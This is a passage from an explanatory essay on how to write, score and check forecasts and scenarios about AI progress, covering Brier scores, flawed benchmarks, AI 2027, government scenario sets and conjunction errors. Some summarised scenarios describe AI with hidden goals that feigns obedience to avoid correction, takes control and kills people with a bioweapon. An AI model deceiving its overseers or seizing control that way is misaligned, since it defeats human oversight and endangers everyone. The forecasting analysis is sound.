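| Spending on data centres falls | 20% | No | 0.04 | −0.22 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.148 | −0.45 | | 0.139 |

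Her 0.148 is better than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time, but the simple rule did slightly better still, so her score is no evidence that she knows anything beyond the trend. A common way to express this comparison is the skill score, 1 − *B*/*B*₀, where *B* is the forecaster's Brier score and *B*₀ is the baseline's. Hers is 0.41 against answering 50% every time and −0.07 against the rule.

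"No change" is a fair baseline for things that seldom change, such as borders, but for a quantity that has grown steadily for years, the baseline should be continued growth. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, was 169. The top score when she wrote was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year, which gives 169.5. If her forecast turns out to be right, it will have done only about as well as extending the trend. Other people's forecasts can also serve as a baseline, but often there aren't any. In the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027*, the author defended the scenario's benchmark forecasts as close to the mark, but admitted that he knew of nobody else's predictions on the same tests to compare them with.

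Claims that were already true at publication should not count. If the invented forecaster adds five of them, at 99% each, her average Brier score improves from 0.148 to 0.074. *AI 2027* devotes several paragraphs of its 2025 story to how companies train models and write down rules for their behaviour. In its grading, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that this was already true at publication and called it an easy prediction. It would be better to label such passages as background from the start.

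### Point values, distributions and paired tasks

*AI 2027* gives single values within a story, such as $35 billion in revenue for OpenBrain in 2026. These are easy to read and remember, but neither scoring rule applies to them because they have no probabilities attached. A grader can only measure how far off or how late each one is. She also can't tell what a miss means, because events in the story happen sooner than its authors' median forecasts.

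In a survey, each respondent can give a median and a range that she thinks has an 80% chance of containing the answer. A grader can then check whether the medians were close and whether the ranges were too narrow. But respondents answer the questions one at a time, so their answers do not show how they think one development would lead to another.

Cotra's format is between these. In January 2026 she wrote an easier and a harder task for each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In *Hurtling through 2026*, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she graded all ten predictions as of 13 August.

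| Area | Task at 80% | By August | Task at 20% | By August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute video | Not yet | A festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
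| Designing games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Anyone can understand these tasks, and the two in each pair fall on either side of what she expected. She concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

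The doubtful cases show where the criteria were loose. Cotra graded the predictions with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable thought an AI had probably organised a children's party somewhere without anyone publicly reporting it, but Sol did not think one had, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. A rule that only documented cases count would have settled this. In mathematics, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that an AI could explain such work well enough to write the paper. Cotra considered the prediction "beaten in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics. She also decided that her two video tasks had been too close together.

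One criterion changed between the two posts. In January's text, the AI had to match a top player of Slay the Spire 2, while the version Cotra graded in August specified a top player with 50 hours of practice. The change made no difference here because AI is well short of both standards, but forecasters should keep a dated copy of their exact wording.

Five predictions at each confidence level are also too few to measure calibration. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time will get three or fewer out of five right about a quarter of the time. One whose 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time will get at least four right about a third of the time.

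### How forecasters did on 2025

The largest published test of near-term AI forecasts in a common format is AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the survey tests one school of thought more than it tests forecasters in general.

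Seven of the eleven questions required a numeric answer. The last column below gives the error of the median forecast divided by the error of a forecast of no change. A value under 1 means that the median forecast was more accurate.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error relative to "no change" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
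| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.77 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.04 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.56 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7.9 |

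The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Respondents underestimated Cybench scores, partly because they thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores, and greatly underestimated revenue. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. On public concern, repeating the old figure would have been much more accurate than the median forecast.

The starting values complicate grading. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. About a third of the forecasters on the leaderboard had already answered, so the later scores are a harsh baseline for them. The starting value for revenue was too low because it relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the true total at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that, the fastest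 growth many respondents had in mind, gives $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

The other four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own official risk level for its models in four areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised all three. Two of the three medians were on the right side of 50%, but their average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to conclude much from. The fourth question, on persuasion, was not graded because OpenAI dropped the category. These questions also depended on a company's decisions about itself. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that Anthropic had raised its own biological safeguards because it "could not rule out" the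 need for them, which is weaker than finding that its models are dangerous.

Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. The outcome fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of those for revenue. This suggests overconfidence about revenue, but the 111 revenue ranges are weaker evidence than they seem because they were all checked against the same outcome. One surprising year could make most of them miss.

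Lifland decided how each question in the survey resolved and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard, as he explains in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This was a sensible precaution against bias in grading, and someone who publishes a forecast alone can go further by having somebody else grade it.

### When the indicator fails

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, which an AI tries to fix without seeing the tests used to grade its answers. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project graded this against 74.5%, while *Checking in on AI-2027* used 82%, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached in late September by making several attempts in parallel. One reader replied that parallel attempts shouldn't count if they cost more than paying an engineer. The forecast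 did not specify how many attempts a model was allowed.

OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro. In February 2026 its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of the problems or their official solutions from memory, which means the models had seen some of the answers in training.

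About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most about 84%, which is below both the 85% in *AI 2027* and the survey's median of 88%. A model can exceed this limit by guessing what a faulty test requires or remembering the answer, and Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Even so, the faulty problems make the shortfall in 2025 poor evidence that AI was learning to program more slowly than forecasters had expected.

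Scores can also change because the test or the testing software changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", reports that upgrading its testing software in February 2026 raised scores significantly. OSWorld's developers replaced their test with a corrected version in July 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 28% to 36% on the new version while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%, so no simple adjustment could convert the old forecast of 65% to the new version.

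A forecaster can guard against some of this by naming the version of the test, who runs it and how many attempts count. She can't foresee every fault, so an important claim should rest on several indicators. If each of three indicators has a 25% chance of becoming useless before the deadline, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two remain useful is 84%. Two public benchmarks do not fail independently, since the same training data can spoil both. Combining a benchmark with other kinds of measures is safer, such as a controlled trial of how much time AI saves programmers and the revenue from coding tools.

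A forecaster should also decide in advance how to combine her predictions into an overall score. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions in the AI Futures Project's grading were about computing power. Averaging all fifteen put progress at 75% of the predicted pace. The team preferred to combine categories so that computing power would not dominate the result, which gave roughly 65%. That choice is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the team had announced it in April 2025.

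The fallback rule specifies what happens when an indicator fails. For a coding forecast it might read: "If the benchmark's developers withdraw it or change more than a tenth of its tasks, use the second indicator, at the threshold stated here. If that has failed too, the prediction is void." Cotra had a simple rule of this kind for Slay the Spire 2, which was to switch to a similarly complicated game released later if an AI's training data turned out to include guides to the original choice. A void prediction should stay in the published results, marked as void, because a forecaster who can quietly drop questions will be tempted to drop the ones she was getting wrong.

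## Writing the long-range narrative

The long-range part starts from the world that the near-term predictions describe. A forecaster whose checkable predictions end in December 2026 assumes they come true and asks what would happen next. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* this way, one year at a time, and his team used the same method for *AI 2027*.

### Writing forwards

The forecaster first lists her assumptions, such as which company leads and by how much, how much AI speeds up research, and what each government knows. She then writes the first three months of 2027, working out what each actor would do and what would result. She then treats everything in that period as fact, including developments she gave only a one-in-three chance, updates her list, and writes the next three months from it. She doesn't decide in advance how the story ends. If the story becomes unbelievable to her,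 she goes back to the earliest period that looks wrong and rewrites from there.

The AI Futures Project drafted its scenario many times. The team wrote a first period that ran to mid-2025, continued until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo.

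The method is uncomfortable to use. Kokotajlo says in *What 2026 looks like* that he had to make up a lot to get the detail he wanted, and that constantly asking what would really happen made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". At several points he kept a development that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. In the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2027*, he wrote that he had stopped the earlier essay at 2026 because he "chickened out".

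Those stopgaps matter more in a story written forward in time, because each becomes a premise for everything after it. A forecaster should keep a list of them and revisit them once the draft is complete, starting with the earliest.

Some parts of *AI 2027* came from separate forecasts rather than from asking what would happen next. According to Lifland, its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began. On the biggest questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned (have goals its developers did not intend) and how much the government would intervene, the team chose the outcomes it thought most likely. To decide what the AI would want, the team wrote out several hypotheses and used the one it favoured, although Lifland recalls giving it only about a 10% or 20% chance. This approach is acceptable, but a reader who disputes one of these developments should look at the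 forecast behind it, because the team did not derive that development from earlier events in the story.

### Why stories written from the ending mislead

An author who starts from an ending chooses earlier events because they lead to it. The resulting narrative can be coherent at every step and still mislead readers about what to expect, as a hypothetical numerical example shows.

Suppose that a serious AI accident has a 20% chance of happening in 2027. If it happens, the United States and China sign a treaty limiting AI with a probability of 50%. If it doesn't, they sign one with a probability of 5%. The chance of a treaty is then

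0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Futures with an accident account for 10 of those 14 percentage points, so 71% of the futures that contain a treaty also contain an accident. An author who has already decided on the treaty will naturally include the accident, since it explains why two rivals would sign. But a reader who takes the story as a forecast will expect the accident, even though it has only a 20% chance of happening.

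The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is an example. After finishing the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing, the AI Futures Project returned to the branching point and wrote the path it thought most likely to lead to humans remaining in control. Filan suggested that humanity gets luckier than it should in several places in the slowdown ending, and Lifland agreed. The calculation above explains why, since most paths to an outcome that usually requires luck include some.

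Working backwards is the right method for finding out what a good outcome would require. *AI 2040* describes the future that the AI Futures Project recommends, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The steps towards that delay are not a forecast of what governments will probably do.

### What tabletop exercises add

An author working alone has to think for every side and can easily let a rival make whatever move the plot needs. In a tabletop exercise, each player has one role and pursues that role's interests, so when one side makes a mistake, another is more likely to exploit it. About 25 such exercises informed *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project says participants have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. Every game has involved cyberattacks, and some have included an invasion of Taiwan.

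In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games of a similar exercise, Intelligence Rising, over four years. They report that races between AI developers were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and nations were hard to align.

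These observations are useful evidence about how people reason in a role, but much weaker evidence about how often something would happen in the world. The AI Futures Project's game starts with China having just stolen the leading American model, so we should expect the players to hack each other. The players also don't risk losing a real election or war in a four-hour game. A forecaster gets the most from an exercise by noting moves she had not thought of, such as the lie detector one of Kokotajlo's players proposed, and then judging separately how likely each move is.

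### Three tests for a draft

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, provides a set of questions for checking a story. They were written for people who propose policies. Someone proposing a law or treaty should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and being unable to do so is a bad sign for the proposal. The same questions also work for checking a forecast.

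The simplest question is "what happens next?" Many accounts of the future stop at a phrase such as "America wins the race to AGI". The writer Gwern, whom the post quotes, asks what the winner would then do. In this scenario, China's leader sees that he has fallen behind, declares a national emergency and expects to have his own AGI within a year. America could use that year to sabotage Chinese computers, bargain, or do little besides enjoy its economic growth, and each choice leads to a different story. The question also helps with economic claims. If a forecast says that office workers who lose their jobs to AI will move into manual work, its author has to say how many such jobs there are and how long AI researchers will take to automate those too.

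A writer can also check whether the scenario's world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its limits and what the others are doing. *AI 2027* applies this to the theft of OpenBrain's model. In mid-2026 Chinese intelligence thinks it can probably steal the weights only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can take the current model or wait for a better one and risk losing the chance. Either choice is defensible, but a draft in which they never considered stealing anything would need an explanation. The same reasoning applies later to the misaligned AI, which doesn't try to escape because OpenBrain will let it design its own successor as long as it seems obedient.

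One reader objected that this test is useless for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls the reader attributed to ego or whim. The reader argued that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television, American policy would change even though neither country's incentives had. The AI Futures Project allows for actors who are ignorant or fail to coordinate, as long as the author states the reason. That requirement is fair, but it only partly answers the objection, because an author can use the test to notice when a leader ignores his interests for no stated reason, but not to predict which leaders will do so or when. The test should be more dependable for a company that needs revenue than for a head of state.

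The third question is whether earlier events make later ones possible. While drafting *AI 2040*, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had built a superhuman coder. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. The realisation also changed their views on what governments should be doing now.

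Adding a verification programme was the right repair for a recommendation, because if the pause is desirable and needs verification, governments should start work on verification. In a forecast, the same repair would be a mistake unless somebody was likely to fund the programme anyway. A forecaster who finds that a treaty in her scenario depends on missing technology should first estimate the chance that the technology will exist in time. If that chance is low, she should remove the treaty, because adding whatever a later event requires means writing the scenario backwards from its outcome.

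The AI Futures Project also suggests testing a draft with "what if?" questions. What if alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend, is much harder than expected? What if the head of the company secretly wants to be a dictator? What if progress is slower, and China has time to build its own supply chain for chips? The answers can help a forecaster find which assumptions the ending depends on. If the ending stays the same when she changes an assumption, she needn't spend long defending that assumption.

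A draft scenario can pass all of these tests and still be very unlikely to happen. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. A client can reject a firm for not having a blueprint, but wouldn't have reason to hire a firm just because it has one.

### The story in which too little happens

Writing forwards has its own bias if the author always picks the most likely next development. Lifland gave an example on AXRP in which something extremely disruptive has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely entry for any month is "nothing", so an author who always writes the most likely entry will never include a disruption. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one disruption in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%.

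The quiet story is more probable than any other single story. A story whose only disruption comes in May 2028, for example, has a probability of about 1%. But there are 36 stories with exactly one disruption, one for each month, and together they come to 37%. Stories with two or more disruptions make up the remaining 29%. The author has picked the most likely single story, which has no disruptions, even though the probability of at least one is 66%.

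The problem is much worse when there are several independent kinds of disruption. If there are five kinds, each with a 3% chance of happening in any month, the chance of three years without any disruption is about 0.4%, and an average three-year period contains more than five disruptions.

The omission also affects dates, because many of the disruptions a forecaster might list, such as a financial crisis or a war over Taiwan, would slow AI down. If each disruption delayed AI by six months, a 3% monthly risk of one would add about six and a half months on average to a three-year story. The quiet story leaves out this delay, which is one reason a forecaster's most likely date can be earlier than her median.

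Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises and that the team perhaps should have sampled more. To sample surprises, a forecaster can list the kinds of disruption she takes seriously before drafting and give each a monthly probability. For every month of the story, she draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each kind, and the event happens if the number is below its probability. She then writes the event into the story and treats it as given, like everything else. She has to keep the results she draws, because if she redraws until a disruption arrives at a convenient moment, she is choosing the plot again.

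The obvious drawback, as Lifland pointed out, is that critics will focus on the event. They will be right that it was very unlikely, even though a story with no such events would have been less realistic. A single draw can also dominate the narrative. If war breaks out in the first month, the rest of the story is about the war, and readers learn little about how the author expects AI research to go. The monthly probabilities are also mostly guesses.

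An easier approach is to keep the quiet path as the main text and add two or three short variants with sampled disruptions. If AI still automates its own research in all of them, but later, the author has learned that this development doesn't depend on the absence of disruptions. She can also describe a disruption by its effect. "The supply of advanced chips falls by half for a year" covers a war, an earthquake and a trade embargo, so it is more likely than any one of them and has the same effect on the story.

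### Two endings from one fork

*AI 2027* branches once, in October 2027, after news of OpenBrain's misaligned model leaks. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the model. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

Lifland gave AXRP several reasons for writing two endings even though the team considered the race ending more likely. The team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make people think they were more confident than they were, and they hoped two would appeal to a wider audience.

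The *AI 2027* team also learned from writing the second ending. They spent some time trying to write a version that would still end well if solving alignment took longer than a pause of two or three months, but they couldn't make one realistic because it needed geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to justify. Their failure reflects the limits of their imagination as much as the state of the world, but it does suggest that few good options remain by October 2027 in the story, with China so close behind. When they later described a more hopeful future at length in *AI 2040*, they wanted the US and Chinese governments to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder, a stage that *AI 2027* reaches seven months before its endings diverge.

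Where a scenario forks matters as much as how many endings it has. An earlier fork could have included an ending in which the crisis never happens.

### Sets of contrasting scenarios

Planners who want to cover more possibilities usually start from a list of uncertainties and combine them. The British Government Office for Science based its June 2026 scenarios on six: how capable AI becomes, how widely developers and countries share access to it, how secure it is, how much people use it, how far it displaces workers, and how well nations cooperate. Every scenario has a position from 1 to 5 on each of the six.

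The office first used this method in 2023, when it created its first set of scenarios with more than 70 experts. That set had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. Officials compared the outcomes with one another and removed combinations that did not make sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the scenarios, made job displacement a separate uncertainty and added a more hopeful scenario called Augmented Growth.

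| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | What else distinguishes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited use, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Freely available models nearly match the best, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | People supervise most tasks, and many new jobs appear |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Many office workers lose their jobs, and profits mostly go overseas |
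| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems during an arms race |

The first two scenarios both have the lowest capability score on the scale, but they differ in who has the technology and how well defences hold up. A minister who compares them can see that slow progress in AI would not by itself make the country safe, which a single story about slow progress might not show.

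The office left out any action by the British government so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. The scenarios therefore suit policy testing but not forecasting, because a real government would respond. The office also admits that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, although law, cost or public distrust could prevent that.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 factors and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It treated each factor as something that either happens or doesn't, which gave 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they removed any world with an AI arms race in which AI had not automated AI research, because they doubted that governments would race without it. They grouped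 the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and wrote each one year by year. Some storylines share the same opening until a distinctive event separates them. Twenty outside experts gave feedback.

The researchers left out some combinations for reasons other than probability. They thought worlds with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse were plausible, but did not pursue them because worlds with misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers. The share of scenarios that go badly therefore reflects what the researchers wanted governments to think about, and is very little guide to the odds. They considered attaching likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it.

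The published version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer or many are in control. In Plateau, progress has stalled by early 2027, and the leading company bets on a final training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and cheap, modest AI gradually becomes part of ordinary life. In the other it succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research collective breaks that model's safeguards, and hackers then use uncensored versions for a wave of automated attacks. In Arms Race, the researchers had assumed that rivalry would end in open conflict, but reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the team wrote both endings.

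Writing several scenarios instead of one lets forecasters include surprises without presenting any of them as their best guess. In both of the British scenarios with slow progress, AI companies' valuations fall in 2028, and the fall spreads to the wider market. The think tank's set includes an invasion of Taiwan in one ending and a major AI incident in another scenario.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, estimates that people can reason directly about combinations of at most four to six factors. It cites a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors, whose possible values combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Kilian and colleagues used a computer to reduce these to four, guided by a survey of experts, so the four scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. Considering each factor separately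 avoids this problem but misses how the factors interact. For instance, someone who prefers AGI to arrive in twenty years rather than five might change her mind if she learned that alignment is easy.

### Choosing a form

A single detailed path best suits an author who wants to say what she expects and be open to correction. It forces her to settle questions that a summary would let her avoid, and it gives critics a definite claim to dispute. A single path is a poor basis for planning, because even her best guess is unlikely to happen in full, and a policy that works in that story may fail in most others. Branches are useful when the outcome depends on one decision or one unknown and she wants to show how much it matters.

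A set of scenarios is better for a government department or company that has to plan before it knows which future will arrive. If a plan works in every scenario, the planners don't need to know how likely each one is. Usually, though, a plan works in some and fails in others. Convergence Analysis observes that planners then have to decide which group of scenarios is more likely. They can therefore use a set to identify the questions that most need a forecast.

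A forecaster writing in two parts can borrow from scenario sets without giving up her best guess. The near-term part can serve as a shared opening, as in the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, with the first fork where that part ends. The fork should concern the variable that matters most to the rest of the story. In *AI 2027*, that would have meant one branch from January 2027 in which AI speeds up AI research as the authors expected, and another in which the speed-up stops growing. The second branch could be much shorter. Readers who doubted the intelligence explosion could then have examined a scenario without one, and the speed-up measured during 2027 would have been a signpost, an observable development named in advance that favours one branch over the other.

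## How probable a detailed narrative is, and how probable it feels

A detailed story about the future is very unlikely to happen in full, however careful its author, because each added step makes the whole story less probable. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% per step, it is about 35%.

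| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

If the ten steps are equally likely, each must have a probability above 93% for the story to be more likely than not. Few claims about what a government will do in 2028 deserve that much confidence.

### Multiplying the steps correctly

The calculation works only with conditional probabilities. For three events A, B and C,

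P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Multiplying the separate probabilities of the events in a story can give a figure that is far too low, because the events often share a cause. Suppose AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow, and three events (AI automates coding, a government takes over a leading lab, and two powers negotiate a treaty) each have a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each event has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. Once the first event has happened, progress is probably fast, so the second is 82% likely, and after both of them the third is 89% likely. Multiplying can also give a figure that is too high. For example, if a theft makes a company tighten its security, a second theft is less likely than the first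 was.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a real danger look negligible. A sceptic might list ten things that have to go wrong before a catastrophe, give each an 80% chance and conclude that the risk is 11%. But a step may be nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened, and at 95% per step the risk is 60%. The sceptic can also lengthen the list by dividing almost any event into smaller ones, and each added step lowers the total unless it is given a probability of 100%.

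Forecasters make a serious mistake when they treat the probability of one way an outcome could happen as the probability of the outcome itself. A house is very unlikely to burn down because a guest drops a cigarette on the sofa while the smoke alarm has no battery, but houses also burn down for many other reasons. If a catastrophe can happen in twenty independent ways, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Readers can check each step of a story by asking whether the outcome could still happen without it. If it could, the step's probability affects the probability of the story, but the outcome may be much more likely.

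Thinking in stories encourages this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) pointed out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that judging probabilities by imagining scenarios favours an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A plan with ten steps, each 90% likely to succeed, fails 65% of the time. Yet success is more likely than any single way of failing, just as the quiet story is more likely than any single disruption.

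### The story, its main turns and its outcome

How likely *AI 2027* was depends heavily on whether a reader means its exact story, its main developments or its broad outcome. The exact story includes every detail, such as a leak in October 2027 and a bioweapon in 2030. The main developments are the few that everything else depends on, such as AI automating AI research and acquiring goals its makers did not intend. The broad outcome of the racing branch is that an AI with unintended goals ends up in control, by whatever route.

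The team chose what it thought most likely at the main turning points, but that doesn't make the combination likely. If there are four turning points and the chosen outcome at each has a 50% chance if the earlier ones happened, the chance of all four happening is about 6%.

Even the favoured option for a detail can be improbable. In the story, the AI comes to value things that help with almost any goal, such as knowledge and power, for their own sake. Lifland gave those specific goals only a 10% or 20% chance, so the exact story could be no more likely than that. He told AXRP that any specific prediction of an AI's goals would be unlikely. But he thinks the broad outcome is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, and he regards the bioweapon as just the mechanism the team happened to choose.

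Counting futures is an easy way to keep the levels separate. The numbers below are invented, except that the third row uses 15% for the AI's goals, which is the middle of Lifland's range.

| What has to happen | Futures out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Misaligned AI ends up in control by 2040, by any route | 200 |
| It does so after automating AI research during a race between the United States and China | 60 |
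| The AI also has the specific goals in the story | 9 |
| It also kills everyone with a bioweapon | 2 |

If a critic proves that AI will never have those goals, he has ruled out the exact story, but most of the futures with the broad outcome may remain. Even if the AI has those goals in 15% of all 200 futures, his proof removes at most 30. It may remove none, since the AI in those 30 futures might have had other goals that were just as bad. Likewise, a good argument for the first row doesn't support the bioweapon. Read the Sequences' *Burdensome Details* describes how futurists make this mistake. They present several strange ideas in one story and support one of them, and the listener accepts them all because they came together. The essay advises asking of each detail how anyone could know it.

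### Why detail makes an outcome feel more likely

The probability in each row of the table can't be higher than the one above it, because every future that fits the more detailed description also fits the less detailed one. Probability theorists call this the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman found that people often break it, in tests that included forecasts of real events.

In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events that might happen in 1983. In July they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, mostly professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios at work. One group judged an outcome alone and another judged the same outcome together with a possible cause, so nobody compared the two versions. Everyone used a nine-point scale from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more". The table gives geometric means, which are less distorted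 by a few high answers than ordinary averages are.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Mean | With a cause | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended | 0.47% |
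| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

The forecasters who judged an invasion together with a suspension of relations gave the pair more than three times the probability that another group gave a suspension alone. The inconsistency is more than threefold, because relations could also be suspended without an invasion. If half of all suspensions would follow an invasion, a forecaster who gives a suspension 0.14% should give the pair 0.07%, about a seventh of what the first group gave it.

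Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are together, so the high probability of a suspension after an invasion raises their estimate for the pair. The effect was smaller for oil, perhaps because a fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. In a related test, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked what he might have done. 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict when the list gave no motive, compared with 50% when it said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely and doesn't come to mind at once. An author looks for the same qualities when choosing a motive for a character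 in a scenario.

The more detailed question in Istanbul didn't necessarily lead to the worse estimate. Someone who had never thought of Poland should raise her estimate of a suspension when she learns of a plausible way it could happen. So the 0.14% may have been too low, the 0.47% too high, or both. Tversky and Kahneman also chose their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results can't be used to judge how common such errors are elsewhere.

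Merely imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not differ. In both experiments, asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it did not increase the effect.

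An author who has spent a year on one scenario has imagined it far more thoroughly than Carroll's students imagined an election, but that doesn't necessarily determine what she believes. While Kokotajlo was writing *AI 2027*, his median date for the start of the intelligence explosion moved later by a year, the opposite of what Carroll's result would suggest.

### What scenario exercises do to confidence

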